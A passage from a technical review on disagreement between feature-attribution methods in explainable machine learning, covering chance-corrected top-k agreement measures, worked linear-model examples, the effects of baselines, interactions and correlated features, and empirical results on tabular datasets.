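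Correcting for chance also changes how agreement appears to depend on k. Kuncheva generated ten random orderings of the features and computed three measures at each list length k. The Jaccard index rose steadily with k, although any agreement was due to chance. A measure based on Hamming distance, which counts the features that appear in only one of the two lists, was high for both short and long lists. Only the corrected index stayed near 0 at every length.

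The corrected index can still be high for long lists. Kuncheva ran a selection procedure ten times on a spam-filtering dataset with 57 features. With enough evaluations at each step, every run chose the frequency of the dollar sign first. Agreement dipped after that, but the runs were fairly consistent again towards the end because they agreed on which features were redundant.

### Several methods and unequal lists

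Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures of how consistently a procedure selects features. They wanted a measure that accepts feature lists of different lengths, falls as the selection of each feature becomes more variable, has fixed bounds, reaches its maximum only when all lists are identical, and has a constant average for random lists. None of the 15 had all five properties. Kuncheva's index lacked only the first, because it requires lists of equal length.

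Their own measure compares how much the lists vary with how much random lists would vary. For each feature f, let s²(f) be the sample variance of its ones and zeros across the lists, and let k̄ be the average list length. The measure is

1 − (average of s²(f) over all features) / ((k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)).

In the seven-feature example, only E and F are on just one of the two lists. Each has a variance of 0.5, so the average over seven features is 1/7. The denominator is 5/7 × 2/7 = 10/49, so the ratio is 0.7 and the result is again 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Nogueira and colleagues proved that their measure equals Kuncheva's whenever all lists have the same length. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among raters, if one treats each list as a rater who sorts the features into "in" and "out".

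The extension to lists of unequal length is useful for attributions when k varies by method, as it did for Kamp and colleagues. If one method selects three of 21 tokens and another selects the same three plus four more, the measure gives 0.475. Random lists of these lengths average −0.05, so zero is slightly above chance agreement when the lengths differ this much.

Nogueira and colleagues also give confidence intervals, but these don't transfer directly to attribution methods because they assume that the lists are independent samples from one procedure, such as the same selection algorithm run on many resampled datasets. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients are specific methods chosen for comparison, not samples drawn from a larger population of methods.

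Nogueira and colleagues interpret agreement using a scale from the literature on raters, in which values below 0.40 are poor, values from 0.40 to 0.75 are intermediate to good, and values above 0.75 are excellent. By that scale, the agreement in the seven-feature example is poor, although its raw value of 0.8 passes Krishna and colleagues' threshold. The cut-offs are conventions and are not based on what users of attributions need.

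### Which features to count in d

The correction assumes that a random method could pick any of the d features, which is doubtful when many features plainly don't matter. Suppose a model uses only 28 of its 128 inputs, and two methods both give the unused ones a score of zero. If the methods then order the 28 used features at random, their top-5 lists have an average agreement of 5/28, or 0.18. With d = 128, the corrected agreement is 0.15, which looks like weak but real similarity. With d = 28, it is 0. Both figures are defensible, since the methods agree only on which inputs the model ignores.

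The same question arose when Fury and colleagues ranked 22,283 genes by how much their activity differed between patients and healthy people. They did this for three autoimmune diseases and compared the rankings for each pair. The lists shared more genes than chance predicts, and the largest excess was 600 to 800 genes, at list lengths between 5,000 and 10,000. Many of the genes were barely active in anyone, and when Fury and colleagues removed the 7,000 least active, the largest excess fell to between 400 and 600. The diseases still had clearly similar rankings, but part of the original excess came from genes that were unlikely to rank high in any study.

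A researcher can avoid deciding which features to count by using real lists instead of random ones for the baseline. The baseline is then the agreement between the first method's list for one prediction and the second method's list for another prediction of the same model. These lists still include the features each method usually ranks highly, so any agreement above the baseline concerns the individual prediction, which is what a local attribution should explain. This baseline is stricter than k/d, because two methods that always list the same five features would show no agreement above it.

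### Short lists from many features

When k is a small share of d, chance has little effect on top-k agreement, though other difficulties arise. Two random top-5 lists from 1,000 features share no features 97.5% of the time, and correcting for chance lowers a feature agreement of 0.8 only to 0.799.

Feature agreement moves in steps of 1/k. For a single prediction, it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 at k = 5, and only 0 or 1 at k = 1. Averaging over many predictions smooths the result, but a user who looks at one prediction sees the steps. Measures that give extra weight to the top features have the same problem. *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists* (2015) criticises average overlap for being highly sensitive to single items at the top. If two methods swap their first two features and otherwise agree completely, feature agreement at k = 5 is 1, but average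 overlap to depth 5 is 0.8 because the overlap at depth 1 is 0. With more than two lists, the common overlap stays at 0 until some item has appeared on all of them.

The other difficulty is that tiny differences between nearly tied features can decide which ones make the list. Suppose that, of 1,000 features, five are clearly important, 20 are somewhat weaker and about equally important, and the rest are negligible. Two methods that both score the features this way will have identical top-25 lists. At k = 10, each list includes only five of the 20 similar features, chosen by tiny differences in score. If those differences are unrelated across the two methods, the lists share the five strong features and on average 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 of the others, so the expected feature agreement is 0.625. Correcting for chance barely changes this, since the chance level is only 0.01. Agreement falls below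 1 because the cut splits a group of features that both methods score almost equally. Kamp and colleagues similarly object that a fixed k can exclude tokens whose scores are close to those on the list.

### A few strong features among many weak ones

How agreement changes with k depends on how importance is distributed over the features. The next two cases are mathematical illustrations, not measurements of real attribution methods.

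In the sparse case, a model has 1,000 features and only five of them matter much. Both methods put these five at the top and rank the other 995 at random, as they might if the remaining scores were mostly noise. For any k of at least 5, the lists share the five strong features and, on average, (k − 5)²/995 of the others. The expected feature agreement is

(5 + (k − 5)²/995) / k.

Top-k agreement is 1 at k = 5, 0.50 at k = 10, 0.14 at k = 100, 0.50 at k = 500 and 1 at k = 1000. It falls at first because each longer list adds features that the methods ranked at random, and it rises later because two long lists have to overlap.

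Agreement is lowest at k = 71, where it is 0.13. In general, with m shared strong features among d features, the minimum lies near k = √(m × d), and agreement there is about 2√m/(√d + √m). With five strong features, it would be 0.67 for 20 features and 0.33 for 128. Minimum agreement is lower when inputs have more features, even though the methods find the important ones just as well.

Because feature agreement follows a U shape as k grows, the same value can reflect either real agreement or chance. Feature agreement is 0.50 at both k = 10 and k = 500. At k = 10, nearly all of it comes from the five strong features, and the corrected value is also 0.50. At k = 500, nearly all of it is due to chance, and the corrected value is 0.005.

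The methods agree exactly on the features that matter, but rank correlation over all 1,000 features barely reflects this. It averages 0.015, less than half a standard deviation from chance, because it gives the top of the ranking no extra weight. A researcher who saw only this number would conclude that the methods had nothing in common.

### Importance spread over many features

In the dense case, importance varies smoothly over all the features and no small group stands out. Suppose the logarithms of the two methods' absolute scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking, so of the distribution's parameters, only the correlation affects agreement.

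With many features, the expected feature agreement is the probability that a feature above the first method's cut is also above the second's. When each list contains half of the features, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π = 0.795. The table compares the dense case with the sparse one for d = 1000. The dense values assume a very large number of features, so they are approximate at k = 5 and k = 10.

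| k | Chance level | Sparse case | Sparse case, corrected | Dense case | Dense case, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.337 | 0.334 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.377 | 0.371 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.141 | 0.095 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| 250 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.015 | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.795 | 0.590 |
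| 1000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | 1.000 | – |

After correction, agreement in the sparse case falls sharply once k passes the number of strong features, while agreement in the dense case keeps rising until the list contains half of them. Measuring agreement at only one k doesn't reveal this difference. At k = 10, for example, the corrected values are 0.50 and 0.37, which could easily come from two similar datasets.

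Short lists agree poorly in the dense case because features near a high cut rank that high partly by chance. A feature at the first method's top-1% cut scores 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Its score under the second method is, on average, only 0.8 × 2.33 = 1.86 standard deviations above, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it has a 22% chance of being in the second method's top 1%. By comparison, a feature at the middle of the first ranking has a 50% chance of being in the second method's top half.

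For a normal copula with any correlation below 1, the overlap approaches 0 as the share does. A copula describes how the ranks of two quantities depend on each other, regardless of the quantities' scales, and this limit of the overlap is called its upper tail dependence. *Asymptotic tail dependence of the normal copula* (Kondo, Saito and Taniguchi, 2012) studies the limit for insurance and finance, where the question is whether two risks become extreme together.

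Kondo and colleagues warn that this does not make the top ranks independent, because the overlap falls very slowly. At a correlation of 0.5, they calculate an overlap of 0.324 for the top 10%, 0.129 for the top 1% and 0.054 for the top 0.1%. The last figure is 54 times the chance level. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the overlap shrinks in proportion to s^((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)), where s is the share of features in the top set and ρ is the correlation. The exponent is 1/3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1/9 for 0.8, compared with 1 for independent rankings.

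Real rankings can behave like the dense case. In *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012) studied lists of genes that predict cancer outcomes. A normal distribution fitted the genes' scores well in all six of their datasets. The disagreement came from noise in one scoring method rather than from a difference between two methods, but the mathematics is the same. They calculated that a study would need around 1,000 patients for its list of the top 1% of genes to overlap by about half with the true list, but the actual studies had a few hundred at most.

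Zuk and colleagues also found that the overlap of top lists is much more sensitive to noise than pairwise rank agreement, which has no sharp cut-off. At a correlation of 0.8, their formula for pairwise rank agreement gives 0.795, the same as the overlap when each top list contains half the features. Unlike the overlap of two fixed-length lists, pairwise rank agreement keeps that value as the number of features changes.

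This matters when comparing narrow and wide datasets. Suppose an analyst always looks at the top five features, and the two methods' log-scores always have a correlation of 0.8. Feature agreement would be roughly 0.88 with seven features, 0.68 with 20, 0.47 with 128 and 0.34 with 1,000. Correcting for chance gives about 0.57, 0.57, 0.45 and 0.33. The correction removes the difference between seven and 20 features but leaves most of the decline beyond 20, even though the correlation is the same on every dataset.

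## Why methods give different answers about the same prediction

Suppose a linear model predicts house prices in thousands of euros. It adds 3 for each square metre of floor area and 20 for each bathroom, and subtracts 1 for each year of age and 8 for each kilometre from the city centre. The table describes the house whose predicted price is being explained, a reference house in the city centre, and the average house in the data.

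| Feature | Weight | This house | Reference house | Average house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor area (m²) | +3 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Bathrooms | +20 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Age (years) | −1 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Distance to centre (km) | −8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, Vanilla Gradient returns wᵢ and Gradient times Input returns wᵢxᵢ. Integrated Gradients returns wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline, here the reference house. If the features are independent, SHAP returns wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the feature's average.

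| Feature | Vanilla Gradient | Gradient times Input | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floor area | +3 | +300 | +30 | +15 |
| Bathrooms | +20 | +20 | 0 | −10 |
| Age | −1 | −60 | −10 | −30 |
| Distance to centre | −8 | −40 | −40 | −8 |

The four methods each rank a different feature first: bathrooms, floor area, distance and age. All the scores are exact and correct, but they measure different things. One more bathroom would add 20 to the price, while floor area accounts for 300 of the price. The house costs 20 less than the reference house, mostly because of its distance from the centre, and 33 less than the average house, mostly because of its age.

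Vanilla Gradient also depends on the units. With distance in metres, its score would shrink from −8 to −0.008, while the other three methods' scores would stay the same. Gradient times Input depends instead on where the scale has its zero. If the model used the year of construction, 1966, in place of the age, every predicted price could stay the same, but the feature's score would change from −60 to +1,966. SHAP would still give −30, and Integrated Gradients would still give −10 with the same reference house.

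### Which methods resemble each other

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input doesn't change it, and SmoothGrad returns the same weights as Vanilla Gradient. Averaging along a path from zero doesn't change the gradient either, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns each weight times its feature value, wᵢxᵢ, as Gradient times Input does. LIME and KernelSHAP also return wᵢxᵢ if they switch a feature off by setting it to zero.

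For nonlinear models, the same pairs of methods converge in limiting cases. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats all of these methods as linear approximations of the model over different neighbourhoods of the input. SmoothGrad approaches Vanilla Gradient as its noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline approaches Gradient times Input if it averages the gradient only over the part of its path close to the input.

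The paper tested this on 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates a country's life expectancy from 20 features. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input formed a second group with similar scores.

Whether two methods agree depends more on whether their scores include the feature's value than on the usual division into gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, which is a poor guide to agreement. Versions of LIME differ in whether they include the value. C-LIME, which adds random noise to the input instead of switching features off, converges to the same scores as SmoothGrad. Two studies that both report results for "LIME" may therefore have measured different things.

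### Baselines and preprocessing

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. They reproduced the disagreement on the COMPAS dataset, where methods often ranked the features of a single defendant differently. But when they compared the scores for one feature at a time across all the defendants, the scores correlated strongly between methods, except for the plain gradient methods.

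In the house example, the two scores for any one feature, wᵢxᵢ and wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), differ by the constant wᵢmᵢ, so they have a correlation of 1 across many houses. But the constant is 285 for floor area, 30 for bathrooms, −30 for age and −32 for distance, and subtracting such different amounts reorders the features within each house.

Koenen and Wright then simulated data with 12 features whose true effects they knew and trained neural networks on it, repeating this 200 times. When they standardised the numerical features, so that zero was the average value, most methods other than the plain gradients tracked the true effects and one another. Without scaling, or when they only divided each feature by its largest absolute value, methods with a zero baseline did worse, especially on nonlinear effects. Using the average as the baseline largely fixed this problem. How an analyst scales the data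 can therefore affect how well the methods agree.

"Mainly" is still too strong for real data. The correlations ignore any shift or rescaling of a feature's scores, so they can be high even when the top-k lists differ. The simulated features were also uncorrelated and did not interact, as Koenen and Wright acknowledge, so two of the other causes could not affect the results.

In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the researchers checked whether each method's top 10 contained them. Vanilla Gradient, which had been among the worst at measuring contributions, was almost perfect when the effects were linear. Methods with a single baseline did clearly worse. Judging by the formulas, this is probably because a feature the model uses always has a nonzero weight, but it scores zero under SHAP or a mean baseline when its value is average.

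Disagreement caused by different baselines need not grow with the number of features d. In a linear model, each score depends on one feature alone, so if the added features resemble the existing ones in their weights, values and averages, the rank correlation between two methods stays about the same. The correlation may fall if the added features come from one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own column of zeros and ones. For each category that an input doesn't belong to, Gradient times Input gives zero, while SHAP gives −wᵢ times the category's frequency.

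### Interactions between features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, the model f = x₁x₂ + 4x₃ predicts 10 for the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, x₃ = 1, and 6 of that comes from the interaction between x₁ and x₂. The features are independent and each averages zero. The table gives the scores from SHAP and two other methods. Partial dependence (PDP) fixes one feature at its actual value, lets the others vary over the data, and measures how far the average prediction moves. Permutation importance replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and measures how much the prediction falls on average.

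| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| x₂ | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| x₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Partial dependence ignores the interaction, SHAP divides it equally between the two features, and permutation importance counts it in full for both. As a result, x₃ ranks first under two of the methods and last under the third.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* that partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance can disagree only when the model contains interactions between features. They split the model into a constant, a part for each single feature, and a part for each group of interacting features. All three methods credit a feature with the whole of its own part. When m features interact, partial dependence credits each feature with none of the interaction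 part, SHAP with 1/m of it, and permutation importance with all of it.

Methods can also agree on an input when the model has interactions. In the example, if x₁ were 0, the interaction would contribute nothing and the methods would agree. The theorem assumes that the methods use the same reference data and fill in missing features the same way. It doesn't cover Vanilla Gradient, which disagreed with SHAP about the house even though the house model has no interactions.

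Laberge and colleagues found that three methods disagreed about the feature "working day" in a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Over the whole dataset, permutation importance ranked it second of ten features, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the feature changes when people cycle but has little effect on the average number of rentals.

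More features make more interactions possible. Seven features can form 120 groups of two or more, and twenty can form over a million. Larger groups also widen the gap between methods, since permutation importance gives each member of a ten-way interaction ten times as much credit as SHAP does. But the model may not use any of these interactions. A linear model has none, however many features it has, and in an ensemble of decision trees of depth three, no interaction involves more than three features. This source of disagreement may therefore grow with the number of features, depending on what the model has learned.

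### Correlated features

SHAP uses the expected prediction when some features are unknown. It can fill in the unknown values by marginal masking, which draws them from the data regardless of the known features, or by conditional masking, which draws them only from cases that match the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that includes the terms x₃ + 2x₄. The feature x₃ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and x₄ equals x₃ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose both features are 1, so these terms add to 3. Under marginal masking, the Shapley values are 1 for x₃ and 2 for x₄.

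Under conditional masking, each feature also carries information about the other. Learning that x₃ = 1 raises the expected value of x₄ from 0 to 1, and so raises the expected total from 0 to 3. Learning that x₄ = 1 raises the expected value of x₃ to 0.76 and the total to 2.76. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which they can be revealed gives 1.62 for x₃ and 1.38 for x₄. This reverses the ranking, although both analysts would say they used SHAP.

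Conditional masking can credit a feature that the model does not use. If the model were only 2x₄, marginal masking would give x₃ a score of 0, but conditional masking would give each feature a score of 1. Crediting x₃ is a fault if the user wants to know which inputs the model uses, but reasonable if they want to know which facts about the case predict its output.

Disagreement of this kind may also grow with the number of features, d. It does when the added features record nearly the same thing, such as readings from neighbouring sensors, but not when they are independent. Correlation also makes equally accurate models rank features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers that disagreement, which is between models rather than methods.

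### Splitting the data into regions

A model may have strong interactions over the full dataset but few within parts of it. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. The methods disagree strongly about x₁ on the full dataset, but they agree within each side of the threshold, where the model is linear.

The FD-Tree method searches for such thresholds automatically. It tries splitting the data on different features and values, keeps the split that leaves the least interaction, and repeats the search in each part. The attribution methods then run separately in each region, using only that region's data as the reference.

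The researchers tested FD-Trees on random forests and boosted trees trained on six datasets. Any split tends to bring attributions closer together, because predictions vary less within a region and all the scores shrink. To control for this, they compared FD-Trees with random splits and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. The ordinary trees shrank the scores most, but the FD-Trees reduced disagreement more, so at least part of the gain came from removing interactions.

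Herbinger and colleagues extended the approach to correlated features. The next table shows what percentage of the original disagreement remained on test data in their results for the bicycle data. One, two and three levels of splits produce up to two, four and eight regions. The interaction rows compare scores that include all of a feature's interactions with scores that include none, and the correlation rows compare conditional with marginal masking.

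| Source of disagreement | Model | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactions | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Interactions | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Correlation | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Correlation | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |
| Correlation | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |

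These reductions are large, but they come from one dataset with ten features, and smaller scores may account for part of them. They also measure the distance between scores, not how much the top-k lists overlap.

Splitting also changes what the attributions mean. In a region that contains only working days, every hour is compared with other working-day hours, so "working day" scores zero under marginal masking. The methods now agree, but none of them measures how much the working day affected the prediction, and that information has to come from the tree.

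The approach is probably less suited to data with many features. A tree with three levels has at most seven splits, so it can split on at most seven features. Herbinger and colleagues add that smoothly changing effects may need many regions, which makes the result harder to read.

### The size of the neighbourhood

Methods that agree on linear models can rank features differently when the model is nonlinear. For f = x₁² + 12x₂ at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, Gradient times Input gives x₁ a score of 18, because the slope with respect to x₁ is 6 at that point, and gives x₂ a score of 12. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives x₁ a score of 9, because the average slope from 0 to 3 is 3. The score for x₂ is still 12, so x₂ now ranks first.

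*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* proves that no method can be the most faithful everywhere if the model is not linear. For any linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where it fits badly. The error there is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best single linear model over all inputs.

This also undermines an obvious way to settle disagreements, which is to change features and see which method best predicted the effect. In the paper's tests on the life-expectancy network, the method that did best depended largely on how the features were changed. When the researchers set the features that each method had ranked lowest to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input were best at identifying features that didn't matter. When they added random noise to those features instead, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad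 were best.

The neighbourhood a method samples can grow with the number of features, d, even if the analyst keeps the same settings. If SmoothGrad adds noise with standard deviation σ to each feature, the typical distance between a noisy copy and the original input is σ√d, which is 2.6σ for seven features, 11.3σ for 128 and 100σ for an image of 10,000 pixels. If the model curves sharply over such distances, SmoothGrad's attributions may differ more from Vanilla Gradient's as features are added, but the distance matters little if the model is nearly linear.

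### Estimation error

The causes described so far would remain even with unlimited computing power. LIME and KernelSHAP also introduce sampling error, because they estimate d coefficients, one per feature, from a limited sample of the 2ᵈ possible combinations of features.

Having many possible combinations of features makes the coefficients hard to estimate only when the features interact. If switching features off has purely additive effects, d + 1 combinations determine the coefficients of all d features exactly, one with every feature on and d with a single feature off. For 128 features, that is 129 combinations out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Interactions scatter the model's outputs around the fitted line and act as noise in the regression.

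Suppose that LIME switches each feature on with probability ½ and weights all n samples equally, and that the outputs scatter around the best linear fit with standard deviation σ. Each coefficient then has a standard error of about 2σ/√(n − d), where d is the number of features. With n = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.006 for seven features and 0.007 for 128. But if the scores add up to 1 and are spread evenly across the features, the average score falls from 0.143 to 0.008. The standard error therefore grows from 4% of a typical score to 87%, and the ranking becomes largely random.

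If importance is concentrated in a few features, their scores stay well above the noise. But an input with many features has more unimportant ones that might enter the top-k list by chance. The largest error among seven unimportant features is typically about 1.7 standard errors, and among 128 it is about 2.8.

With a fixed number of samples n, estimation error must eventually become a problem as the number of features d grows. Once d + 1 exceeds n, the regression has no unique solution, even for an additive model, unless the analyst adds a constraint such as LIME's limit on the number of nonzero coefficients. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* adds that LIME implementations don't appear to check the fit on held-out samples, so they can overfit when there are few samples.

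Sampling error is also the easiest cause to detect and reduce. Running the same method twice reveals it, and taking four times as many samples roughly halves it. Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input have no sampling error, since a single backward pass through a neural network can compute all d derivatives. Integrated Gradients replaces its integral with a finite sum, and an analyst can check the result by comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′).

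### Should the methods agree at all?

It would be odd to ask whether 20 for bathrooms or 300 for floor area is the right answer about the house. Laberge and colleagues say disagreement is to be expected because the methods characterise models differently. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed". They list five choices that affect an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the range of perturbations, and the rule for passing credit back through a network.

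Specialists disagree even about what an attribution should return for a linear model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* argues for the weights, since they recover the model, and recommends Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad, among others, for continuous data. Koenen and Wright want scores proportional to wᵢxᵢ, since these products add up to the prediction, and call the same two methods unsuitable for measuring contributions. Neither position rests on a mathematical mistake, because recovering the model and accounting for its prediction are different goals.

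Most people who receive an attribution never see the choices behind it. A rejected loan applicant reads the list as the reasons for the rejection. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that applicants may want those reasons to contest the decision, while the bank would prefer a list that is hard to contest. They argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for its output, so the bank can choose whichever method suits it without stating anything false. In their example, four methods explained a boosted tree's prediction about one person, which was based on 12 features. SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while DiCE, a method that looks for small changes that would reverse the decision, gave its largest score to the ninth.

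The reply shows that a list of top features is incomplete without a statement of what the scores measure, and that whoever chooses the method has some control over the reasons other people see. It doesn't show that the methods ought to agree.

Even a user who knows the method may draw the wrong conclusion from its scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

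When a model has a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. A score of zero therefore means only that the prediction is average, and the model's output could be rising, falling or flat at that point.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any number of features, any behaviour of the model near the input and any score for a feature, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both that behaviour and that score. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. A user who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising the feature would raise the output. The result doesn't apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient when the question concerns a very small change.

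This result is a worst case over all possible models, so the researchers also tested whether the scores for trained networks could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both tables and images. Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It finds that nothing definite can be concluded about a model from a local explanation without assuming that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

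The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues compares different models that receive the same score, not different methods applied to one model, so it doesn't show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, as Sarpong and Commey claim. For each model in the proof, every complete and linear method gives the feature in question the same score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can therefore agree on a feature's score and still reveal nothing about what would happen if the feature changed.

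Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Values near zero don't justify that conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by testing the model directly. For example, to find out whether a second bathroom would raise the predicted price of a house, a user can change the number of bathrooms from one to two and run the model again.

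## How much methods agree on tabular data

Krishna and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, a random forest and an ensemble of boosted trees on each of their two main tables, COMPAS (seven features) and German Credit (twenty). They then explained the models' predictions for 1,198 defendants and 200 loan applicants held out from training. All six attribution methods work on the logistic regression and the neural network, which gives 15 pairs to compare. Only LIME and KernelSHAP work on the two tree models, which gives one pair.

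The researchers used 2,000 samples for LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, after checking that more samples would barely change the scores, the ranks or any of the six agreement measures.

The models were not very accurate. On COMPAS, the logistic regression was right 75% of the time and the network 73%. On German Credit, they were right 65% and 64% of the time. In the standard version of that dataset, 70% of applicants are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be more accurate than either. Attribution methods can describe a bad model as correctly as a good one, but findings about bad models may not apply to models a bank would use.

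### Which pairs agree

On COMPAS, Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, by every measure, at every k and on both models. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. German Credit showed broadly the same pattern, with less agreement overall. LIME agreed most with the other methods.

Linear models and logistic regression both produce these same two groups if Integrated Gradients uses a zero baseline. In logistic regression, the output is p = σ(w·x + b), where the sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The derivative of p with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The four gradient-based methods therefore produce only two rankings, by the size of wᵢ or of wᵢxᵢ.

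Sarpong and Commey summarise these experiments as showing median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. That can't be true of every pair, given the two that agree strongly.

Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression, for both tabular datasets and across measures. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods are more likely to give different false explanations. This may explain some of the extra disagreement, but Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input disagree even on a logistic regression, where neither makes any error. Methods within each group rank the features of a logistic regression identically, so their agreement on a network can only be the same or lower.

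The researchers also tried a seventh method, L2X, which trains a second model to select the most informative features. It agreed poorly with the other six on COMPAS.

### The COMPAS results against chance

On COMPAS, the methods scored somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures, and these two also have the highest chance levels. The table gives each measure's chance level for top-5 lists drawn from seven features, assuming each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. It also gives a chance-corrected version of the cut-off below which Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial.

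| Measure | Chance level | Cut-off | Cut-off after correction for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | 0.714 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | 0.357 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Rank agreement | 0.143 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.071 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Methods that agree barely more than chance can therefore meet the 0.75 cut-off for feature agreement, whereas only very similar methods reach 0.75 for rank agreement. On German Credit, a feature agreement of 0.75 at k = 5 is still 0.67 after correcting for chance, so methods that meet the cut-off there agree well beyond chance.

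The weighted version of rank agreement gave higher values on COMPAS than the plain version. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the weighted version being more lenient. Its chance level is also much higher, at 0.49 instead of 0.14, so part of the increase would appear even between unrelated rankings.

Rank agreement and signed rank agreement both fell as k rose, because the methods matched more often near the top of the rankings. If two methods always matched in the first two positions and never below, their rank agreement would be 1 at k = 2, 0.4 at k = 5 and 0.29 at k = 7. The scores at the top are probably further apart, so small differences between methods are less likely to reorder them.

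For the COMPAS network, the first version of the paper reports that 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. The 2024 version reports 14. These counts are weak evidence that nearly all the methods contradict one another, because a pair with negative correlations for only 1% of the 1,198 defendants, or about twelve people, would still be counted.

With only seven features, even closely related methods are likely to have a few negative rank correlations. If the logarithms of two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.8, one or two defendants in a hundred would have a negative rank correlation by chance. High values for a single defendant are just as unreliable. Two random rankings of seven features reach the cut-off of 0.50 about 13% of the time, and a correlation has to be about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The averages over all defendants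 have standard errors of at most 0.009, so they are better evidence of how closely two methods agree.

### A hundred networks per table

Krishna and colleagues trained one network per table, so their results could depend on the particular network. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks on each of three tables, varying only the random starting weights. The Rashomon effect is when many different models fit the same data about equally well. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best one's, which left 99 for Dry Bean (measurements of seven kinds of bean), 100 for Breast Cancer and 51 for Ionosphere (radar signals).

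They ran five methods on every network: Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME. For each network, they ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least similar, then checked whether the ranking was the same across networks.

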